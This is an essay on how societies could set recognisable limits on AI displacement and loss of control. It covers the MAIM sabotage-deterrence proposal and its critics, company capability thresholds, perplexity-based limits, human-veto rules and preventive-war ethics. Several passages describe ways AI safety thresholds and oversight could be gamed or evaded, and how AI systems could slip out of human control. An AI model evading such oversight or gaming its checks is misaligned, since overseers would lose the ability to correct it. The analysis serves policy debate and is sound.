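The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some limits hold better than others. Enemies often can't negotiate, so each has to guess where the other expects to stop. They tend to settle on a place that stands out, such as a river, because neither would expect the other to stop at an unmarked line two miles beyond it. Schelling gives the example of poison gas, which armies kept off the battlefields of the Second World War largely without discussing it. A complete ban was simple, whereas allowing some gas would have required agreement on how much, where and when.

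In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrated what strategists call salami slicing, where someone passes a limit in small steps because there is no clear place to draw the line. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, then he wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer could choose any reasonable setting on his dial because nobody else had to recognise it, but parties who distrust one another need a line that all of them can recognise. A ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons provides one, as "no gas" does. Letting AI decide at most 30% of benefit claims is more like "some gas", since 31% is hardly different and the ministry can dispute what counts as a decision. Most displacement resembles the benefit claims. Zero would be the easiest limit to recognise,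 but many firms and ministries passed it years ago, when they first bought the software.

### Why people can't just wait until they notice

Research on the climate suggests that it is a bad plan to do without a trigger and wait until the decline becomes obvious. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 to compare the weekly number of posts about weather in each county with local temperatures. People posted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But where the same unusual temperatures came back year after year, the extra posts disappeared after about five years. People seemed to be comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

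People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years, so people still minded the weather they had come to expect. They then applied their estimate to 40 simulations of a century of high emissions. In these, the country became much hotter, yet on average 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected by then.

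Yes-or-no measures may make a slow change easier to see. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skated on a lake in winter. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The trend was equally strong in both graphs. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the temperature graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and those who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. In a second experiment, with 247 new participants and records from five real lakes, the averages were 6.71 and 7.76.

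Less encouragingly, the difference probably arises because yes-or-no data makes more people see a sudden change that isn't there. In another of their experiments, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought it contained a sudden change, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both graphs with a constant rate of change. A statistical model that searched for sudden changes was prone to the same error. In temperature data a gradual shift gets lost in the ordinary variation between years, but in yes-or-no data it looks as if the odds have changed. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

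Liu and colleagues recommend setting "a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions". This is sensible advice for getting people's attention, because a yes-or-no trigger makes them more likely to notice a decline. But it also makes them more likely to believe that something sudden has happened when it hasn't, as when a gradually warming lake fails to freeze for the first time. Anyone looking for a moment of attack therefore risks mistaking the crossing of a threshold for one.

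The climate evidence applies only partly to displacement by AI. People who have dealt with automated officials for five years will probably find them normal, just as they come to find a warm March normal. But losing a job is much harder to overlook, and Moore and colleagues, who studied only average temperatures, thought that people might not get used to floods or wildfires so easily. Liu and colleagues' participants only had to give a rating, not act, and they looked at 80 years of data in about two minutes, whereas people would live through displacement a year at a time. In the survey behind *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which had 1,605 observations, people who had lived through more record-breaking hot days were slightly more likely to say that the heat had got worse, but the records had no clear effect on whether they believed in climate change.

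Official triggers can miss slow changes too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for distinct events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They were much harder to apply to "standing conditions", which harm many people continuously and have no starting date. OpenAI estimates, for example, that roughly 500,000 people a week use ChatGPT while showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A threshold for this kind of harm would be met constantly if any case counted, and might never be met if it required a single grave event.

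Displacement is also a standing condition. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses grow abnormally. But if "abnormal" means worse than last year, a steady decline will never seem abnormal, much as Twitter users stopped mentioning the heat. Each year would have to be compared with a fixed early date. Gomez and colleagues would also count sustained increases, which helps, but they warn that reliable baselines need a lot of data, held mostly by AI companies.

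### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for a trigger that leads to force. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival build AI strong enough to dominate everyone, or risk losing control of it, and that governments would hesitate to attempt such a project because they know this. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

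The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would find out about the project, and then hackers or corrupt insiders might quietly spoil its training runs. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants could follow, then missiles, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these stages known in advance and to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a building that only runs consumer chatbots. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

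The same paper describes unplanned displacement well, as people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". But the threat of sabotage applies to bids for dominance and to projects that might suddenly escape control. A country that gradually handed its economy to AI would not trigger it, even if all countries did so at once. The strategy might even speed up displacement, because it also encourages governments to compete by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces.

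### Vague lines and poor visibility

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even against a bid for dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If the United States approached superintelligence gradually, China would have no obvious place to draw the line. They also point out that governments now regard training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. In Walzer's terms, states do not yet share even a tacit limit that one of them could break.

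*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies circular reasoning in the plan. Governments need inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the line, but they are supposed to get those inspections by threatening to punish a crossing. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. In the war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down.

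Governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Governments might also miss an advance that needs few chips. American officials professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A government that fears such surprises, and knows that its rival fears them too, has a reason to strike before it is sure.

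Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that what they call an intelligence recursion is a usable line. In a recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with full autonomy. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws use words like "reasonable" without defining them and still constrain people. In the worst case, a rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

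This is a fair answer about deterrence, since a vague threat can make people cautious, but a weaker one about justification. If a government learns where the line is only when the sabotage starts, it never agreed to the line, so crossing it reveals little about its intentions. When a law says "reasonable", a judge decides what that means, whereas under MAIM the frightened party decides. The recursion line would also be easy to get around, because a company could keep a few researchers to approve whatever its AI systems proposed and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled in speed with people still in charge, which suggests that much of the danger could arrive before anyone crossed the line.

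Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The original paper's phrase, "preventive sabotage", seems more accurate, because a gain in power isn't preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. That is plausible if a government has declared such an aim or taken steps that serve no other purpose, but much less so if its companies are mostly trying to sell better software.

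### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have also set triggers for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a different reading from Ajeya Cotra of METR. After looking at METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

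Acting on expected progress resembles prevention, while acting on observed progress resembles pre-emption. For a company restraining itself, the earlier trigger, expected progress, is probably better. Acting too soon would mainly harm the company and its customers, and no one needs to have done anything wrong to justify the restraint. But if a foreign government bombed Anthropic's data centres because of the same forecast, it would be starting a preventive war.

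Outsiders should therefore not treat such an announcement as a confession. Doing so would also be unwise, because a company that expected its honest reports to be used to justify sabotage would soon stop making them.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues for it in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

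Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a model does this on material it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the two models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%. A later model began answering long-standing questions in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or 47%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

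Under Pachocki's plan, companies would promise not to pass a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be developing a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting a standard that specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". This is a strength because companies would know in advance how to get the limit lifted.

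The measure itself is weaker. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, so nobody can say whether a limit at 0.70 would come early enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training improved its models a great deal. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

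Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company at the limit could then keep improving its models while its score stayed the same. Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support his objection that perplexity misses much of a model's capability.

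Even a perfect measure of ability would be a poor measure of displacement, because an insurance company can replace its claims handlers with a system far below any limit that OpenAI has in mind. A limit on ability might give people more time to adapt, but whether they stay in charge also depends on what they hand over to the systems they already have.

### A checklist

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line, that others can monitor the line, and that the threat outweighs what the offender stands to gain. A trigger for displacement needs fewer conditions, because there may be no rival to deter. Outsiders must be able to observe it, and it should be hard to obey on paper while breaking it in practice. It must go off while people can still act, and somebody must have stated the response beforehand.

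| Trigger | Observable | Hard to game | Early enough | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research (MAIM) | Poorly, without inspectors inside the company | No. A few people can approve the AI's work. | Disputed. Estimates of the time left run from days to years. | Escalating sabotage |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Only as far as the company allows | Partly. The company judges itself. | Yes, if expected progress is enough | Whatever the company's policy requires |
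| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Only if companies share a test | No. Later training can raise ability without changing the score. | Unknown | No further progress on the score until monitoring improves |

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders can physically find and count. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why this matters in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, but nobody has a comparable instrument for telling what an AI system will do. MIRI accepts that a limit on chips would also delay many useful applications. Such a limit would still not measure how much control people had given away.

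### A draft limit for displacement

A trigger aimed at displacement itself might concern decisions that no human can reverse. A rule could bar public bodies from letting an AI system decide about anyone's liberty, income or vote unless a named official can overturn the decision within 30 days. A body that broke the rule would have to stop using the system until it complied. The line is conspicuous in Schelling's sense because the permitted number of irreversible decisions is zero.

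A ministry could easily satisfy this on paper. An official responsible for 20,000 benefit decisions a month, working 160 hours, has less than half a minute for each. If she overturned hardly any, we couldn't tell whether the system was very good or she had stopped reading. Inspectors could find out by slipping 50 wrong decisions into her pile each month and counting how many she caught.

Even if she caught them all, the ministry might have become unable to work without the system. She could restore one pensioner's income, but nobody could process the other 19,999 claims by hand. Gomez and colleagues treat containing a harm, regaining control, repairing the technical system and restoring society as separate tasks, and a right to overturn single decisions covers little of this. The rule would need a yearly drill in which the ministry ran for a week without AI. The ministry would clearly pass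 or fail, and a failure would probably come well before the country as a whole had lost its last means of recovery.

Some decisions can't wait for an official. An air-defence system may have seconds to fire, and no one can reverse a shot. An exception for emergencies seems unavoidable, but armed forces could use it to automate a great deal, and military automation would matter most in a seizure of power. Fujimoto and Benz recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in September 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of five American missiles was a false alarm. They suggest that rival countries might do best if each insists that the others keep their forces under human control, though they warn that this control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice in time.

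The rule would also miss most of the private economy. No official can overturn a farmer's sale of a field or an insurer's decision to stop hiring, and most people wouldn't want one to. If the rule covered every business decision, a supermarket would need someone to review its automatic milk orders. People could keep full control of their benefits office and still lose their jobs, their savings and much of their influence over what their neighbours believe.

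Competition would also put pressure on the rule. A government that found the drills expensive could openly and lawfully extend the 30 days to 90, or abolish the drills, which would reduce protection without anyone breaking the limit.

If a ministry broke it, the most likely explanation would be a tight budget, and the right response would be to suspend the system and hire staff. If a ruler instead falsified the drill results, dismissed the inspectors and kept the system running in defiance of the courts, the failed drill would still not be an attack, and anyone who wanted to use force would still have to meet the rest of Walzer's test. But they would have much better evidence of intent than the automation alone, because it is hard to think of an ordinary reason for hiding that nobody can take back control of the ministry, while there are ordinary reasons for automating one.

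## What people may do before there is an attack

If a ministry fails its yearly drill, parliament can order it to switch off its AI system and rehire its clerks. A legislature doesn't have to show that anyone has attacked the country or is about to before it forbids something, because the imminence requirement limits only the force that people may use against one another.

### Why a forecast can justify a law

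Cities in earthquake zones make builders reinforce tall buildings, although the next serious earthquake may be a century away and no builder will cause it. Walzer excluded natural disasters from what he called threats, but cities can still prepare for them. A parliament could likewise restrict AI on good evidence that people may lose control of events by 2050, without first identifying anyone to blame.

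A law can rest on weaker evidence than an attack can, because a law usually takes less from people and leaves them ways to respond. A company that may not train a new model loses money, but the rule doesn't kill its staff. Its lawyers can challenge the rule in court, and a later parliament can repeal it and pay compensation, whereas no one can reverse the deaths from a bombing.

Laws also depend on force, but they give people a chance to comply first, which the staff of a bombed data centre do not get. If a company ignored a ban and kept its data centre running, police officers would eventually break down the door. By then, the company would have been subject to a public rule, received a warning and probably had a court hearing, and it would have chosen to carry on. The officers would be there to switch off machines and arrest people, and could normally shoot only if someone attacked them.

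Laws that punish people need a stronger justification than laws that regulate what they build. McMahan thinks that even if protecting the public were the only purpose of punishment, we could reasonably insist on punishing only those who had committed an offence. A parliament may therefore ban a kind of AI because of what it might do in twenty years, but it should not imprison an engineer because of what she might build.

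### Private violence against AI companies

Domestic law gives individuals no right of preventive defence because the police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. As McMahan notes, the police may not kill a suspected future attacker either, but they can try to deter or restrain him, and they can prepare to protect you. A person facing a knife may fight back because there is no time for the police to do any of this. People who expect AI to displace them over twenty years have time to petition, sue, strike and vote.

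McMahan also expects people to misapply any doctrine of preventive war, because most citizens think that the threats their own country poses are just and the threats it faces are unjust. Private individuals would apply such a doctrine no better. If the law let anyone use violence against people whose work they sincerely expected to be disastrous for humanity, an opponent of AI could cite experts to justify attacking a developer. Matthew Barnett expects faster AI development to save billions of lives, and a violent person who sincerely believed that forecast could also cite experts to justify attacking regulators for causing delay.

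Such an attack may already have happened. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Rob Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that officers found a document on him that advocated killing the heads of AI companies, listed names and addresses, and discussed "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm.

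His earlier writing comes close to justifying violence as a way to defend humanity. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay in which he praised the warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas, and asked readers to think of "those who have no chance in defending themselves". He had also expressed the last-chance reading on a server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not one of its activists. It also warned that if people with legitimate concerns have no peaceful channels, more of them may act alone.

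Moreno-Gama does not appear to have made this plea in court. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his mental health came up when he appeared in court on 8 July 2026, and that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing. The court had not yet decided whether he was guilty.

The plea would fail even on McMahan's terms, which are more generous than the law's. In his Paralysis Case, the victim had already gone to the police and couldn't hide, and killing the enemy would have ended the danger. Killing Altman would not have stopped AI development, or even OpenAI. The company's board dismissed him in 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). Those employees and investors would presumably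 have found a successor with the same aims.

### When the courts are being displaced too

This argument against private violence depends on working police and courts, and AI could displace them too. A judge who approved whatever a program recommended would be little help to anyone suing the program's owner. McMahan allows the victim in the Paralysis Case to act alone once the police have failed, so the duty to leave prevention to the authorities weakens as they become less able to act.

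People who lose a case or an election may wrongly conclude that the system no longer works. A better test is whether an ordinary citizen can still win against the government or the largest companies, and whether the loser obeys. If a court orders a ministry to restore a pensioner's benefit and the ministry pays, the court still works, however much software the judge uses. If the ministry ignores one ruling after another, people have good evidence that the court no longer works. Even then, they could hold a general strike, or officials could refuse to carry out orders, before anyone took up arms.

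Even the complete collapse of the courts would not make anyone liable to attack. Shipwrecked sailors on an island without police may defend themselves against a murderer, but they may not kill a shipmate because his skill at fishing leaves fewer fish for them.

American voters could still change their government in November 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers much harder. But he expects both parties to support some narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. A veto may be frustrating, but voters elected the president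 who issues it and will choose a successor in 2028.

### What each measure has to show

One way to judge how much justification a measure needs is to ask what would happen if everyone who sincerely feared a danger felt entitled to use it. The legal philosopher David Luban reasons this way about war in *Preventive War* (2004). He rejects Walzer's argument from the rights of states and defends the ban on preventive war on the grounds that a general licence would make such wars too frequent and too routine.

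Luban makes a limited exception for serious threats from rogue states. He excludes threats to a country's interest in a rising standard of living, and threats whose gravity doesn't depend on the target's deliberate actions, because including them would again justify too many wars. So neither lost wages nor unplanned displacement, however serious, would qualify.

His argument is much weaker against milder measures. If every parliament felt free to slow down technologies because of distant risks, we would have many pointless regulations and some delayed cures, but not many more wars. The table orders the measures by how strong a case their supporters should have to make.

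| Measure | Who bears the cost | What its supporters should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to build or adopt AI | Mostly whoever declines | Nothing, unless other people depend on the service |
| Disclosure and outside testing | Developers, who lose time and some secrecy | A plausible risk to others |
| Guaranteed human vetoes | Taxpayers and customers, who wait longer for decisions | That the people affected are entitled to someone who can answer for the decision |
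| Caps and pauses | Developers, and anyone the AI would have helped | A credible forecast of grave harm, and reason to think that delay would reduce it |
| Sanctions between states | A whole population, including opponents of its government | A broken agreement or a refusal of reasonable guarantees, after talks have failed |
| Force | People who may be killed | An attack that is coming or visibly in preparation, someone liable for it, and no other remedy |

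The order is only approximate. A hospital that declines to use a diagnostic system owes its patients an explanation if the system would have saved lives. Sanctions that keep medicine out of a country may do more harm than a hacker who spoils a rival's training run. But the hacker acts in secret and gives nobody a chance to object, and the other side may mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

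### Vattel's securities without the war

Vattel's demand for securities, or guarantees about future conduct, need not end in war. Walzer objects that a refusal reveals little about intentions, which is a good reason not to go to war over a refusal but a much weaker reason not to ask for guarantees. Banks have to hold capital and open their books to inspectors, and this isn't usually seen as an accusation of fraud. A legislature could similarly require guarantees from companies that are about to gain great power through AI, and refuse a licence to any company that wouldn't give them.

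If the law required every company to promise to keep people in charge, no domestic competitor could gain by refusing, although foreign companies could still undercut the ones that complied. Such securities would therefore be useful even against unplanned displacement, where nobody intends harm.

States have no licensing authority above them, so they have to offer guarantees themselves. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine what would make an American promise not to destroy rival states believable. The promise would have to hold when America was far stronger than it is now, and penalties that seem large today might then seem trivial. A government that made the promise sincerely might also lose office, or change its mind once it could dominate everyone.

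Patell and Guest explain why a government can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a preventive war. An aggressive one would pay up to 100, because it hopes to dominate the world afterwards. Both would make a gesture that costs less than 20, but only the aggressive government would make one that costs between 20 and 100.

A deposit works better. Suppose the government left something worth more than 100 with a third party and would lose it only by attacking. A restrained government would give up very little, while an aggressive one would no longer gain from an attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A very powerful United States might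 try to take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and its victim at the same time. It might also have become so rich that it no longer cared about the chips.

Their other proposals are more speculative. Engineers might design weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cut the power to military data centres if the United States struck first. Both would need sensors that could not be fooled, and each side would have reasons to learn how to fool them. A weapon that shut itself down when it crossed a certain border would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location. Developers might also train American AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But rivals would struggle to check this, and if the systems passed the restriction on to their successors, people might be unable to correct a mistake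 in it. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic of these measures today.

Deposits could also protect citizens from their own government. Suppose a government automates its police, but the machines stop working unless the supreme court renews a code every month. A ruler who wanted to govern without consent would risk losing his police. An honest government would give up little by accepting this arrangement, so refusing it would be better evidence of bad intentions than the automation itself, though it would not justify an uprising. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had built a secret way around the code.

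### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, asks for several securities of this kind. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants Congress to slow it down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed list of his proposals:

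- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
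- An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and block models that didn't meet them.

California and New York already require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The waiting period and the power to block models go much further, and need the same stronger justification as caps and pauses.

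Under Amodei's last principle, the agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a bill in October that would have restricted the government's power to block models except where they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The bill took a condition that belongs to the ethics of killing and applied it to software. We require a threat to be imminent before people may kill because a mistaken killing is terrible and irreversible, whereas a company loses some months of revenue if the government wrongly blocks its model.

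Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the waiting periods "too fast". A 60-day wait would still allow six generations of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four, if the rest of the work took no time. He says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make small custom models can't. Hot Air adds that draft legislation from Anthropic covered any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, while frontier models supposedly use about 10^27 and California and New York law set the threshold at 10^26. If those figures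 are right, the draft would have covered many models well behind the frontier, and perhaps some smaller firms. Hot Air also objects that many potential evaluators have ties to Anthropic. Congress could address this by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

Other critics fear a different kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak. Common Dreams quotes researchers at the AI Futures Project, who worry that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies could easily game the risk assessments. He adds that evaluators at the laboratories have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's interest in the rules gives Congress reason to look closely at the thresholds, the exemptions and the choice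 of evaluators, though it doesn't make the rules bad.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough. Liability would be especially ineffective against displacement, because the claims handlers who lose their jobs can't sue over a defective product when the software does exactly what the insurance company bought it to do.

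### Acting too early and acting too late

Barnett's argument that delay causes deaths is the strongest objection to a pause. About 60 million people die each year. If a pause delayed by one year medical advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die. The pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance that AI would kill all eight billion of us by more than 0.075 percentage points.

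This looks like a low bar, but Barnett doubts that a pause would meaningfully reduce the risk at all. The main disagreement is over whether it would, which depends partly on what people would do with the time. Researchers might learn to monitor AI systems better, or a less careful rival might catch up. The calculation also leaves out displacement that makes people powerless without killing them, a harm that is hard to weigh against deaths.

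Supporters of a pause often say that it is the safer mistake, because a government can lift a pause but people may never regain lost control. This is only partly true, since patients may die because of a pause, and lifting it can't undo their deaths. The power to block AI models is also dangerous. A ruler who controlled the agency with this power could stop everyone's AI except his own, and so use a law meant to prevent displacement to direct it. These are good reasons to give a pause an expiry date and let courts review it.

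But waiting for certainty is also risky, because legislatures are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Ya Libnan notes that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. If a law takes two years to pass and another two to enforce, its supporters have to start four years before they need it. If they wait until they need it, voters and workers may have lost much of the leverage to get it passed.

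Measures such as disclosure, testing and human vetoes can start early because they do relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They may also provide the evidence a government would need to justify a cap or pause. Violence is a poor substitute for any of these measures, and a bombing would probably make people less willing to listen to peaceful campaigners.

### Would regulation wrong AI systems?

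If some AI systems have moral status, regulators will have to consider their interests too. A cap on building new systems wouldn't wrong the systems left unbuilt, since they wouldn't exist to lose anything. Human vetoes also seem acceptable, since we don't think a judge is wronged when a higher court overturns her ruling, or a newly qualified doctor when he has to wait for a licence.

Switching off systems that are already running would be harder to justify, as would training them so that neither they nor their successors could ever object to how people treat them. If a system can suffer, a regulator who ignores this wrongs it, even if the regulation protects people. Inspectors who test systems for dangers could also look for signs of suffering, although nobody yet knows how to recognise those signs reliably.

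Regulators could protect AI systems from cruelty without giving them political power. Even if a system had interests like ours, there would be good reason not to give it a vote as long as its owner could copy it a million times the night before an election.
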